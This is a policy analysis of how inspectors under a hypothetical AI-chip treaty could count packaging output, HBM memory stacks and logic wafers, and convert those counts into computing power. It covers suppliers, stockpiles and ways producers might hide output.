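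Equipment orders could still give inspectors some warning, because Chen reported in July 2026 that CoWoS machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive. But suppliers may keep quiet. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) describes a gag order covering the CoPoS project's entire supply chain, although a reporter found out about both the project and the gag order.

The best protection against a secret packaging line is that it needs parts from factories that are harder to hide. To make 100,000 B300s, it would need more than 200,000 good dies and 800,000 HBM stacks. A package count is therefore reliable only if inspectors also know where the dies and memory go. If they watched only the declared packaging plants, a government could divert parts to an undeclared plant, and the declared plants' records would show no discrepancy.

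### Stockpiled parts and the date of the count

Some stock of unpackaged dies and memory is normal. In late January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials and $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of this inventory was for AI chips and that HBM made up about half of those chips' raw materials. Its cost estimate for the B200 implies a memory price of roughly $15 per gigabyte. At that price, Nvidia had enough spare memory for about 330,000 B300s, with a plausible range of 180,000 to 490,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 30% of the unfinished units were logic dies that had not entered packaging.

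A package count would include these parts only once they became finished chips, which is mostly an advantage for a production cap. If a country rushed to make dies before the treaty took effect, as Huawei did before it lost access to TSMC, a count of new dies would miss them, but a package count would include them in the country's quota for the year it packaged them.

Counting this late is a bigger problem if the treaty is meant to halt production or give warning before a country leaves. A government could store 1 million B300 dies and 4 million memory stacks while truthfully reporting that it had packaged nothing. With a packaging line that handles 5,000 wafers a month, it could then produce up to 80,000 chips a month, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and use up the stockpile in a little over six months. Countries would have to declare their stored dies and memory when they joined, and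 inspectors would have to keep checking the stores. Packaging capacity is a poor guide to output, but inspectors could use it to work out how quickly a stockpile could become working chips.

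## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, and nearly all of it goes into AI chips, so a count at their factories would include little HBM meant for other uses. But stacks differ so much in capacity and speed that inspectors would learn little from their number alone. China is also building up its own supply, and some AI chips work without HBM.

### From memory wafer to stack

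HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A memory fab prints the dies on 300 mm wafers. For HBM, it also etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power between layers. The manufacturer then glues each wafer to a carrier, grinds it to about 50 micrometres (roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper) and cuts it into dies. A machine stacks eight or more dies on a base die, which manages the connection to the processor, and tiny solder bumps join the layers. After a final test, the stack goes to the packaging plant.

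Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, point out that the US could restrict HBM exports specifically because memory makers produce it separately from the processor. Inspectors would benefit from the same separation. As with packages, they should count the ones that pass the final test, and check the total against the supply of dies:

good memory dies = dies in good stacks + dies in rejected stacks + increase in dies not yet in a finished stack

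A stack 11 mm on a side uses dies of about 120 mm², so around 500 fit on a wafer. Suppose a manufacturer processes 1,000 wafers, and 80% of the dies and 88% of the stacks pass their tests. The 400,000 good dies make about 33,000 twelve-high stacks, of which 29,000 work, enough for roughly 3,700 B300s.

Stacks are also easier to identify than wafers. The industry standard for HBM specifies a register in each stack that records the stack's maker, week of manufacture, serial number and height. A company that designs its own HBM could leave the register out, so a treaty would have to require it.

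### Which unit to use

An agreement could count HBM in stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth, dollars or memory wafers. The table shows how far the first three can diverge, assuming that both versions of Huawei's Ascend 950DT have four stacks.

| Chip | Stacks | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 16 GB | 400 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 4 | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
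| Huawei Ascend 950DT, larger version | 4 | 36 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 36 GB | 2,750 GB/s |

The 910C and Rubin have the same number of stacks, but Rubin has more than twice the capacity and nearly seven times the bandwidth. A quota on the number of stacks would also encourage taller ones. Nvidia's suppliers plan 20-layer stacks, so a quota based on eight-layer stacks would eventually allow 2.5 times as much memory, even if the dies didn't improve.

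Counting gigabytes solves that problem but misses the increase in bandwidth from the B300 to Rubin. Counting bandwidth gives the two versions of the 950DT the same score, although one holds 50% more data. Bandwidth also depends on how fast the buyer runs the connection. Capacity is easier to verify, because inspectors can X-ray a stack, count its layers and multiply by the capacity of each die.

Even the number of layers may become a poor measure of HBM. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei plans to present a design in February 2027 with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has only five layers and that Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them. Inspectors would then have no individual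 dies to count before stacking.

Memory wafers are an even worse unit, because the amount of usable HBM per wafer varies widely. Ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. Taller stacks also waste more silicon, because one bad joint can ruin every die in the stack. If each joint has a 98% chance of working, about 85% of eight-high stacks will work, compared with 78% of twelve-high and 72% of sixteen-high stacks. Wang and colleagues give this waste as one reason they expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to use twelve-high stacks instead of sixteen-high.

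Analysts usually count dollars because memory makers report revenue, not stacks. But prices differ between generations and can change quickly. A 36 GB stack costs $540 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a broker who said that the price in China of one unit of HBM3E, the generation used in the B300, rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. A million dollars would buy about 1,850 stacks at $540 each, but only 250 at $4,000.

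The most practical ledger would list every stack by serial number and add up the gigabytes. It would also record each stack's generation so that the parties could weight faster memory differently.

### The three main suppliers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Most of the inspections would therefore take place in South Korea, but Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments would have to agree too.

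Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals and estimates each quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. By this method, quarterly sales rose from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025, despite a dip from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion along the way. The estimate is sensitive to the market share used. If a company sold $2 billion of HBM, a share of 21% would imply a market of $9.5 billion, and a share of 18% would imply $11.1 billion.

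Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of all HBM in 2026. If Nvidia's 5.9 million chips that year have 288 GB each, they will contain 1.7 billion GB, which implies world output of roughly 3.3 billion GB. That output would be worth $49 billion at $15 per gigabyte and $65 billion at $20. In 2025, Yole Group's *Memory Market Surges Beyond Expectations* projected that the market would reach $98 billion by 2030, but higher prices alone could get it there sooner.

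A 1% error in the 2025 HBM total would amount to $350 million of memory, enough for about 81,000 B300s. A 1% error in the wafer count could hide roughly ten times as many. Inspectors could also check much of the suppliers' records against those of a single customer, Nvidia, which used about 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 46% in 2024.

### A fourth supplier in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the company most likely to become a fourth major HBM supplier. Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers it will set aside for HBM. Their figures are not based on plans published in CXMT's share prospectus, which doesn't mention HBM. About 99% of the company's 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory.

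The table converts their estimates into eight-high stacks, assuming 500 dies per wafer.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's wafers | Stacks a month at 25% yield | Stacks a month at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 78,000 | 219,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 469,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 859,000 | 2.4 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.6 million | 4.4 million |

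The 25% is close to what Wang and colleagues modelled in June 2026 for eight-high stacks of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. They assumed that 35% of the dies would work, and that 70% of the stacks built from those dies would work. They expected a lower yield for twelve-high stacks.

Reports since then suggest that CXMT has moved on to HBM3E with similar yields. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported production in small quantities. According to Popa, Reuters' sources said in October 2026 that CXMT's HBM3E yield was 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that limited production would begin within two months. One source also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in testing. So a generation's name is not a reliable measure of quality either.

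Forecasts of China's total HBM output disagree widely, and the choice of unit makes them hard to compare. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. The chip figure is right only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million dies would fill 875,000 stacks of eight dies, enough for about 77,000 chips at the 70% packaging yield they assume. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, using just under a million stacks.

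When HBM had only three suppliers, a treaty could have covered nearly all new HBM without inspecting any Chinese memory plants. This is becoming less true every year. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. If CXMT's yield stayed at 25% while the other suppliers achieved 70%, those wafers would provide about 5% of the world's HBM. Though small, most of that share would go to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

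Adding one company is manageable, especially since China would have to join any serious agreement to limit AI chips. Chinese inspectors would visit Korean plants and foreign inspectors would visit CXMT, which might make the arrangement easier to accept. But several more companies may follow, which would be harder to manage. XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, already makes some HBM. Its parent, YMTC, which mainly makes flash memory for storage, is developing the vertical connections that HBM needs, according to TrendForce. it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* describes plans for a memory fab in Shenzhen to supply Huawei's AI chips.

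Low yields also make cheating easier. Suppose CXMT processed 30,000 HBM wafers a month and declared a yield of 25% when the true yield was 35%. It could hide about 187,500 stacks a month, enough for almost 47,000 Ascend 950DTs before packaging losses. Inspectors would have to check the rejects, as they would with logic dies.

CXMT currently earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM, so a cap on HBM would cost it little. Wang and colleagues expect the company to expand HBM production anyway, mainly because the Chinese government wants the memory for AI. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on CXMT's commercial interests to keep it within a quota.

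### How a producer could hide HBM

The simplest method would be to make HBM on a line that the company had declared for ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, leaving 320,000 for products other than HBM. If the company diverted 2% of those to HBM, it could make 100,000 extra stacks a month at a 25% yield, enough for about 300,000 Ascend 950DTs a year. That is almost as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

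Memory makers can also switch products on a larger scale. YMTC plans to use about half of a new Wuhan fab for DRAM instead of flash memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. The treaty would therefore have to cover any fab that could make DRAM, even if it has no declared HBM line.

Inspectors could still recognise HBM dies before they are stacked, because they are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and contain thousands of vertical connections. Some high-capacity server memory also has vertical connections, so inspectors would need to compare the dies with registered designs. They could examine wafers at random, as at a logic fab. A memory fab is at least as hard to hide as a logic fab.

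Counting every DRAM wafer would be a fallback, but as with logic wafers, most of the count would be irrelevant output, in this case memory for phones, PCs and servers. Wang and colleagues' estimates for CXMT in 2028 imply that HBM will take up about 830,000 of the world's 2.9 million DRAM wafers a month. That is more than a quarter, compared with the tenth of advanced logic wafers that goes into AI chips.

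Stacking is easier to hide than wafer production because another company can do it in a smaller plant. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT works with the Chinese packaging company Tongfu. According to Wccftech's *Chinese Firm Tongfu Announces Trial Production Of HBM2 Process*, Tongfu has begun trial production of an older generation of HBM. Zuhair's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* describes a similar arrangement in which XMC makes memory for Huawei and packaging companies handle the remaining steps. Inspectors at such a memory fab would see wafers or loose dies leaving, but no stacks.

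Export controls give inspectors only limited help in finding stacking plants. According to Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking chips, the US restricts the machines that fill vertical connections with metal, but not most of the machines that cut, align and bond dies. Inspectors may therefore have no licence records to check for those machines. As with packaging, the best protection would be to track the dies from the fab.

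Finished stacks take up little space and keep for years. Each is less than a millimetre thick, so the 800,000 stacks in 100,000 B300s would occupy about 70 litres without packing material. Huawei is still using its old stockpile. A count of new stacks therefore needs the same checks on stored parts as a package count does.

### Huawei's unnamed supplier

In November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was selling AI chips with its own HBM without identifying the memory's maker, even though no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

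Huawei uses two types of memory in the Ascend 950 series, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the more powerful 950DT, and calls both proprietary HBM. It has not disclosed where or how either is made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). "Proprietary" may mean only that Huawei designed the memory.

Its old stock of Samsung memory is unlikely to supply the 950DT, because most of those stacks hold 16 GB and even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks from a faster generation. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of the year's 950DTs use memory from CXMT and XMC, and that another 80,000 use smuggled foreign memory. Each chip has four stacks, so the origin of around 1.3 million stacks is an estimate. TrendForce reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a single data centre,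 which would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

Huawei's next generation of chips may also depend on foreign memory. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

A perfect count at every known HBM plant would not account for these chips. Inspectors would also have to read the identity of every stack that arrives at the packaging plant and match it to a manufacturer's record. A treaty could treat a stack without a record as a violation. This would shift the burden of proof to the chipmaker, which knows who supplied its memory.

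### AI chips that do without HBM

Even a complete count of HBM would miss chips that use other kinds of memory. Whether other memory can replace HBM depends on how often a chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which is called prefill. The chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decode, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each fetch for all of them, but decode still needs much more bandwidth than prefill for the same amount of calculation.

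Huawei recommends its 950PR chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and its 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's 128 GB of memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, than to HBM. In what appears to be a picture of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR when production started, but very little HBM. The memory could still be a custom design between the two.

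The table compares each chip's 8-bit speed with its memory bandwidth. To run at full speed, a chip with a higher ratio of speed to bandwidth must do more calculations with each byte it fetches.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB of HBM | 8 TB/s | 625 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB of HBM | 4 TB/s | 250 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
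| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB of GDDR7 | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |

By this measure the 950PR is no more short of bandwidth than the B300, because it also calculates more slowly. Five 950PRs match one B300 in both 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth, and have more than twice the memory. But they need about 4,000 mm² of logic silicon, compared with about 1,700 mm² for the B300, and they also need more power and more communication between chips.

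Frontier training could therefore move to chips like the 950PR, though with drawbacks. Training processes large batches of text together, so much of it resembles prefill. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many trial answers and learns from the results. Generating those answers is decode, so a developer might use its scarce HBM chips for that and 950PRs for the rest. Software may be a bigger obstacle than memory for now. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on earlier Ascend chips, which had HBM, and couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

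Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no return to LPDDR, but a limit on HBM would give the company a reason to use it again. Counting LPDDR at the memory factory would not help much, because most of it goes into phones.

AI chips can also avoid HBM by using GDDR, the memory in graphics cards. Epoch AI considers one such card, Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, the closest match to the 950PR and would not be surprised if American AI companies used it for prefill. Its slow links to other chips make it a poor choice for frontier training. It exchanges data through an ordinary PCIe slot at about 64 GB/s in each direction, while a B300 can send 900 GB/s to the other chips in its rack. But a designer could add faster links to a GDDR chip. In 2025 Nvidia announced a GDDR chip for data centres, the Rubin CPX, which was meant for prefill and had a higher 4-bit speed than the B300.

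Some processors keep their data in SRAM, a very fast memory on the logic die. The first chip from Groq, an American company, has only 230 MB of SRAM. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, would need about 435 of these chips to hold it. The design suits decode, especially for customers who will pay for quick answers. Training the same model usually takes around 16 bytes per weight, or nearly 7,000 chips before counting any other data, so frontier training is very unlikely to move to SRAM-only chips.

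Cerebras's wafer-sized processor is a more plausible alternative for training. It has 44 GB of on-chip memory, and separate memory cabinets can feed it the weights one layer at a time. Cerebras has trained language models this way, but they were much smaller than today's frontier models. The company also sells inference with fast decode. Scaling up would take a great many leading-edge wafers, especially since memory takes up part of each processor's area. A country that used these processors to avoid an HBM quota would therefore increase its count of logic wafers.

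## Converting a count into computing power

To convert a factory count into computing power, inspectors work out how many chips the counted wafers, packages or memory would produce, then multiply by the speed of each chip. Poor information about yields can make the chip estimate wrong by a factor of two or more. Not knowing which chip the factory is making can cause a larger error, because Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

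### Epoch AI's formulas, forwards and backwards

Epoch AI starts from the number of chips that a designer makes and estimates the inputs they need:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (die sets per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

"Chips" includes finished chips that nobody has bought yet. A die set is all the logic dies that one chip needs, so a wafer with 62 dies has 31 sets for a two-die chip. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because the dies, interposer and memory in a failed package are all lost.

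An inspector has the inputs and wants the number of chips, so the formulas have to run backwards. Nvidia's B200 makes a good example. When TechInsights (2025) took one apart, it found about two full-sized dies' worth of logic silicon and eight HBM stacks. In its cost estimate for the chip, Epoch AI puts die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, and packaging yield between 65% and 95%. Suppose that packaging yield is 80%, that a logic wafer has 31 die sets, and that a packaging wafer has room for 16 packages, as with the similar B300. Then 1,000 logic wafers give:

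1,000 × 31 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14,880 chips

The table does the same for the other counts. The low and high columns use the ends of Epoch AI's ranges, including a memory price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

| Count | B200s, central estimate | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logic wafers | 14,900 | 8,100 | 20,600 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 CoWoS wafers | 12,800 | 10,400 | 15,200 | 1.5 |
| $50 million of HBM | 13,900 | 10,000 | 17,700 | 1.8 |
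| 3 million GB of HBM | 12,500 | 10,200 | 14,800 | 1.5 |
| 13,000 finished packages | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 1 |

The logic count has the widest range, from 290 million to 740 million TPP for the 1,000 wafers, because it depends on two yields. The two yields are unlikely to both be at their highest or both at their lowest, but an inspector who had only the wafer count couldn't rule it out. Counting memory in gigabytes instead of dollars removes the uncertainty about price, which leaves only packaging yield.

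An error in packaging yield moves the first four estimates in the same direction, so agreement among them doesn't show that the yield is right. Checking the yield requires a count of finished packages.

### What one die, package or gigabyte is worth

| Chip | Logic dies | HBM | TPP per package | TPP per die | TPP per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 15,800 | 15,800 | 198 |
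| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 15,800 | 15,800 | 112 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 192 GB | 36,000 | 18,000 | 188 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 288 GB | 60,000 | 30,000 | 208 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 288 GB | 140,000 | 70,000 | 486 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2 | 192 GB | 37,000 | 18,500 | 193 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 128 GB | 12,000 | 6,000 | 94 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 144 GB | 8,000 | 4,000 | 56 |

Some of the TPP figures come from comparisons between chips, not from datasheets. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that 75,000 B200s have 1.7 times the processing performance of 100,000 H200s, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200. IFP also puts the H200 about 32% ahead of the 910C. The Rubin figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead per chip will reach 17.5 times in 2027. The table leaves out dies that only handle input and output. Rubin has these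 on separate chiplets, so its TPP per die would be lower if a treaty counted them.

TPP per die and TPP per package both vary by a factor of 17.5 from the weakest chip to the strongest, while TPP per gigabyte varies by a factor of less than nine. Designers usually add memory as they add processing speed, so an unweighted count of gigabytes would mislead less than an unweighted count of dies or packages. But it would count chips without HBM, such as Huawei's 950PR, as zero.

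Comparing the H100 and H200 shows what each count measures, because they contain the same logic die, GH100, and differ only in memory. The H100 has five memory stacks, and the H200 has six of a newer generation. The two chips are equal in dies, packages and TPP. The H200 has 20% more stacks, 76% more memory in gigabytes and about 43% more bandwidth (4.8 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s).

The right answer depends on the work. IFP says that processing speed usually limits training and that memory bandwidth usually limits inference, which is running a trained model. For an agreement aimed at frontier training, treating the H100 and H200 as equal is about right, and a quota in gigabytes would overstate the H200's computing power. An inspector who went by appearance could also count six memory stacks on the H100, because its package has a sixth position, which SemiAnalysis says holds a dummy piece of silicon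 for structural support.

Similarly, the smaller 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT has 83 TPP per gigabyte, about 50% more than the version in the table, which uses the same dies.

The computing power per gigabyte of HBM is also changing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, and that the ratio will grow to 9 in 2028. Epoch AI calls its measure TPP, but a footnote shows that it compares 8-bit speeds, which are less favourable to the B300. The 2.7 is an average across Nvidia's 2026 output, which includes both B300s and much faster Rubins.

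If a treaty gave the United States and China equal quotas in gigabytes, the American quota would provide nearly three times as much computing power in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. A memory count would also exaggerate how fast the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's Chinese supply to shrink from 73 times to 11 times over those two years, but the gap in computing power would only halve, from nearly 200 times to about 100.

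Much of this depends on one product, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes it has a 4-bit speed of 38,000 trillion operations per second and 256 GB of memory, or 594 TPP per gigabyte. Early reports gave the chip a terabyte of memory, while more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. At the same speed, a terabyte would mean about 150 TPP per gigabyte and 192 GB about 790. The terabyte version would probably have been faster, so the real difference is smaller. Still, a conversion factor that negotiators agreed on one year could be far off the next.

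### How much of each step goes into AI chips

Inspectors who can't identify AI chips directly could multiply a step's total output by the share that usually goes into such chips. Epoch AI has published two sets of estimates for the share that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025.

| Step | World output, methodology | Share | World output, separate analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm | 3.83 million | about 10% | 3.2–3.5 million | about 12% |
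| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | about 87% | 580,000–625,000 | over 90% |
| HBM | $35 billion | about 90% | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

These companies used about 560,000 CoWoS packaging wafers and 380,000 logic wafers. Their share of leading-edge logic wafers is so much lower than their share of CoWoS wafers because the world makes roughly six times as many of the former.

The two sets differ mainly because the Epoch AI analysis in the right-hand columns compares the year's chips with the output of an earlier period, when factories were making less. Dividing the same 380,000 logic wafers by that period's smaller total gives about 11%, and dividing the 560,000 packaging wafers by the matching packaging total gives about 93%, so timing explains most of the difference for those two steps. Timing doesn't explain the HBM difference, because the same calculation would give nearly 100%. The treatment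 of Nvidia's unfinished chips probably matters there as well, since the separate analysis assumes that half of them had already received memory, while the methodology assumes 70%.

Epoch AI's announcement of the data gives a third set of figures, 80% to 85% for CoWoS and about 11% for logic. The CoWoS figure is for the period after the packaging shortage eased, and the methodology gives similar numbers for those quarters. The 11% is harder to explain, because the announcement also applies it to 2024, for which the methodology gives 7.1%. No recorded revision explains the difference, since the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* lists only the initial release.

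None of these figures is AI's full share. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the data leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several other designers. For HBM, the methodology also cites TrendForce's estimates for the same four companies, which add up to 95%.

AI's share of logic production is rising so fast that the 2025 figure is already a poor guide. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Unlike Epoch AI's figure, their estimate includes networking chips and the processors that sit beside AI chips in a server, but it covers only 3 nm, which Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year. If TSMC makes a similar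 number of 5 nm wafers, AI's 3 nm wafers alone would be nearly 30% of the two nodes' combined output in 2026. Blackwell chips, which use the 5 nm generation, would add to that.

This weakens one of the main objections to counting wafers. In 2025, inspectors would have had to sort through about nine other wafers for every AI wafer, compared with two or three in 2026 on the broader definition.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

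A chip needs a complete set of parts, so a surplus of one part can't make up for a shortage of another:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good die sets, packaging slots, HBM sets)

A packaging slot is room for one package on the line, and an HBM set is all the stacks that one chip needs. Suppose that in one month Nvidia has 2 million good B300 dies, enough for 1 million packages at two dies each. It also has 70,000 packaging wafers with 16 slots each, enough for 1.12 million packages, and 7.2 million HBM stacks, which make 900,000 sets of eight. HBM is the limit, so at a 90% packaging yield the month's output is 810,000 chips. An inspector who counted only dies would expect 900,000 at the same yield.

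Nvidia can store the 200,000 unused dies and package them the next month if more memory arrives, so that month's output can exceed what its new dies alone would allow. Packaging capacity that goes unused in one month is lost. Over several months, the rule therefore has to include stored dies and memory but not past packaging capacity.

The rule also explains why the count of an abundant part is a poor guide to computing power. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and say that at most 20,000 would have been enough to make all of Huawei's dies. They calculate that the full capacity would yield tens of millions of Ascend dies a year. Huawei needs only about 3 million for the chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, because it lacks the memory to make more.

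When different chips use the same scarce part, total computing power also depends on which chip gets it. The H200 and B200 both use eight-layer stacks of HBM3E. The IFP report on production for China points out that the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s, which would have 1.7 times the total computing power. If logic dies were the scarce part, the 100,000 dies in those H200s would make 50,000 B200s, with about 1.14 times the total computing power.

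A designer under a production cap would make the same calculation. If the cap were on stacks, Nvidia would stop making H200s and use the memory in whichever chip delivered the most computing power per stack. So an unweighted cap on any part would gradually allow more computing power, even if every factory complied.

### From packaging to memory to logic

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of that year and 99% in the next. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to 84% by the end of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about 64% in late 2024 to 97% a year later, because export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who were stockpiling in late 2024, and because the B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100.

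Shares like these are only indirect evidence of a shortage. Leading-edge fabs were also busy in 2025, even though AI took only a tenth of their output. But AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, whereas they had hardly anyone left to outbid for HBM. The supply of logic wafers becomes a hard limit once AI companies have taken most of what other customers will give up.

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that this was happening and called logic production the dominant bottleneck. They expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC had no cleanroom space left for more machines, and they thought supply would take at least two years to catch up. IFP reports that in November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had already put demand for 3 nm wafers at three times capacity.

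Later reports agree that logic is scarce, but they describe packaging as still scarce too. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that 3 nm capacity had become even tighter while the CoWoS shortage continued. In June, Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) quoted Wei as saying that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) found all three still short in the third quarter. Memory is also still short, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027.

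Leading-edge logic also became scarce in 2026, while the other shortages continued. There may be no single scarcest step, because companies have secured different amounts of each input. According to IFP, Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output, while TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging it wanted.

Nvidia's reservation also shows why capacity is a poor substitute for a count. At 16 packages a wafer and an 80% yield, 800,000 wafers would be enough for over 10 million B300s, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Rubin's package is probably larger, so fewer would fit on a wafer, and some of the wafers may be for other products or may never be used. Nvidia may also have spare packaging capacity while it waits for memory or logic.

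Smartphone production is the largest source of extra logic wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those, about 109,000, went to AI instead, they would make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, as long as there was enough memory and packaging. The Rubins would provide about 6.2 million H100-equivalents and the TPUs about 3.5 million. Inspectors would therefore need to know the chip design as well as the number of wafers moved to work out how much computing power TSMC had added.

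The scarcest step has changed at least once in two years, so being today's bottleneck is a poor reason to choose a step for counting. A cap that limited production would also make the capped step the scarce one, and companies would size the others to match. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC already does this, since it has no reason to build packaging capacity for wafers it can't make.

### Weighting each chip by TPP

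If each chip counts by its TPP, a quota of 60 billion TPP would allow 1 million B300s, about 430,000 Rubins, 7.5 million Ascend 950DTs, or any mix with the same total.

Weights are easiest to apply to finished packages, because the same die or memory stack can end up in chips with very different speeds. A GH100 die provides 15,800 TPP in an H100 but far less in the H20, the version that Nvidia slowed down for China. An eight-layer HBM3E stack supports about 2,600 TPP in an H200 and 4,500 in a B200. Inspectors at a die or memory factory would have to assign a provisional weight and correct it when the part was packaged.

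Even a finished chip can have more than one peak speed. Nvidia rates the B300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in its 72-chip racks but 13,500 trillion in eight-chip servers, so its TPP could be either 60,000 or 54,000. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. A treaty should use the highest speed that the hardware can sustain in any product, because companies would otherwise register a chip in its slowest form and then sell it in a faster one.

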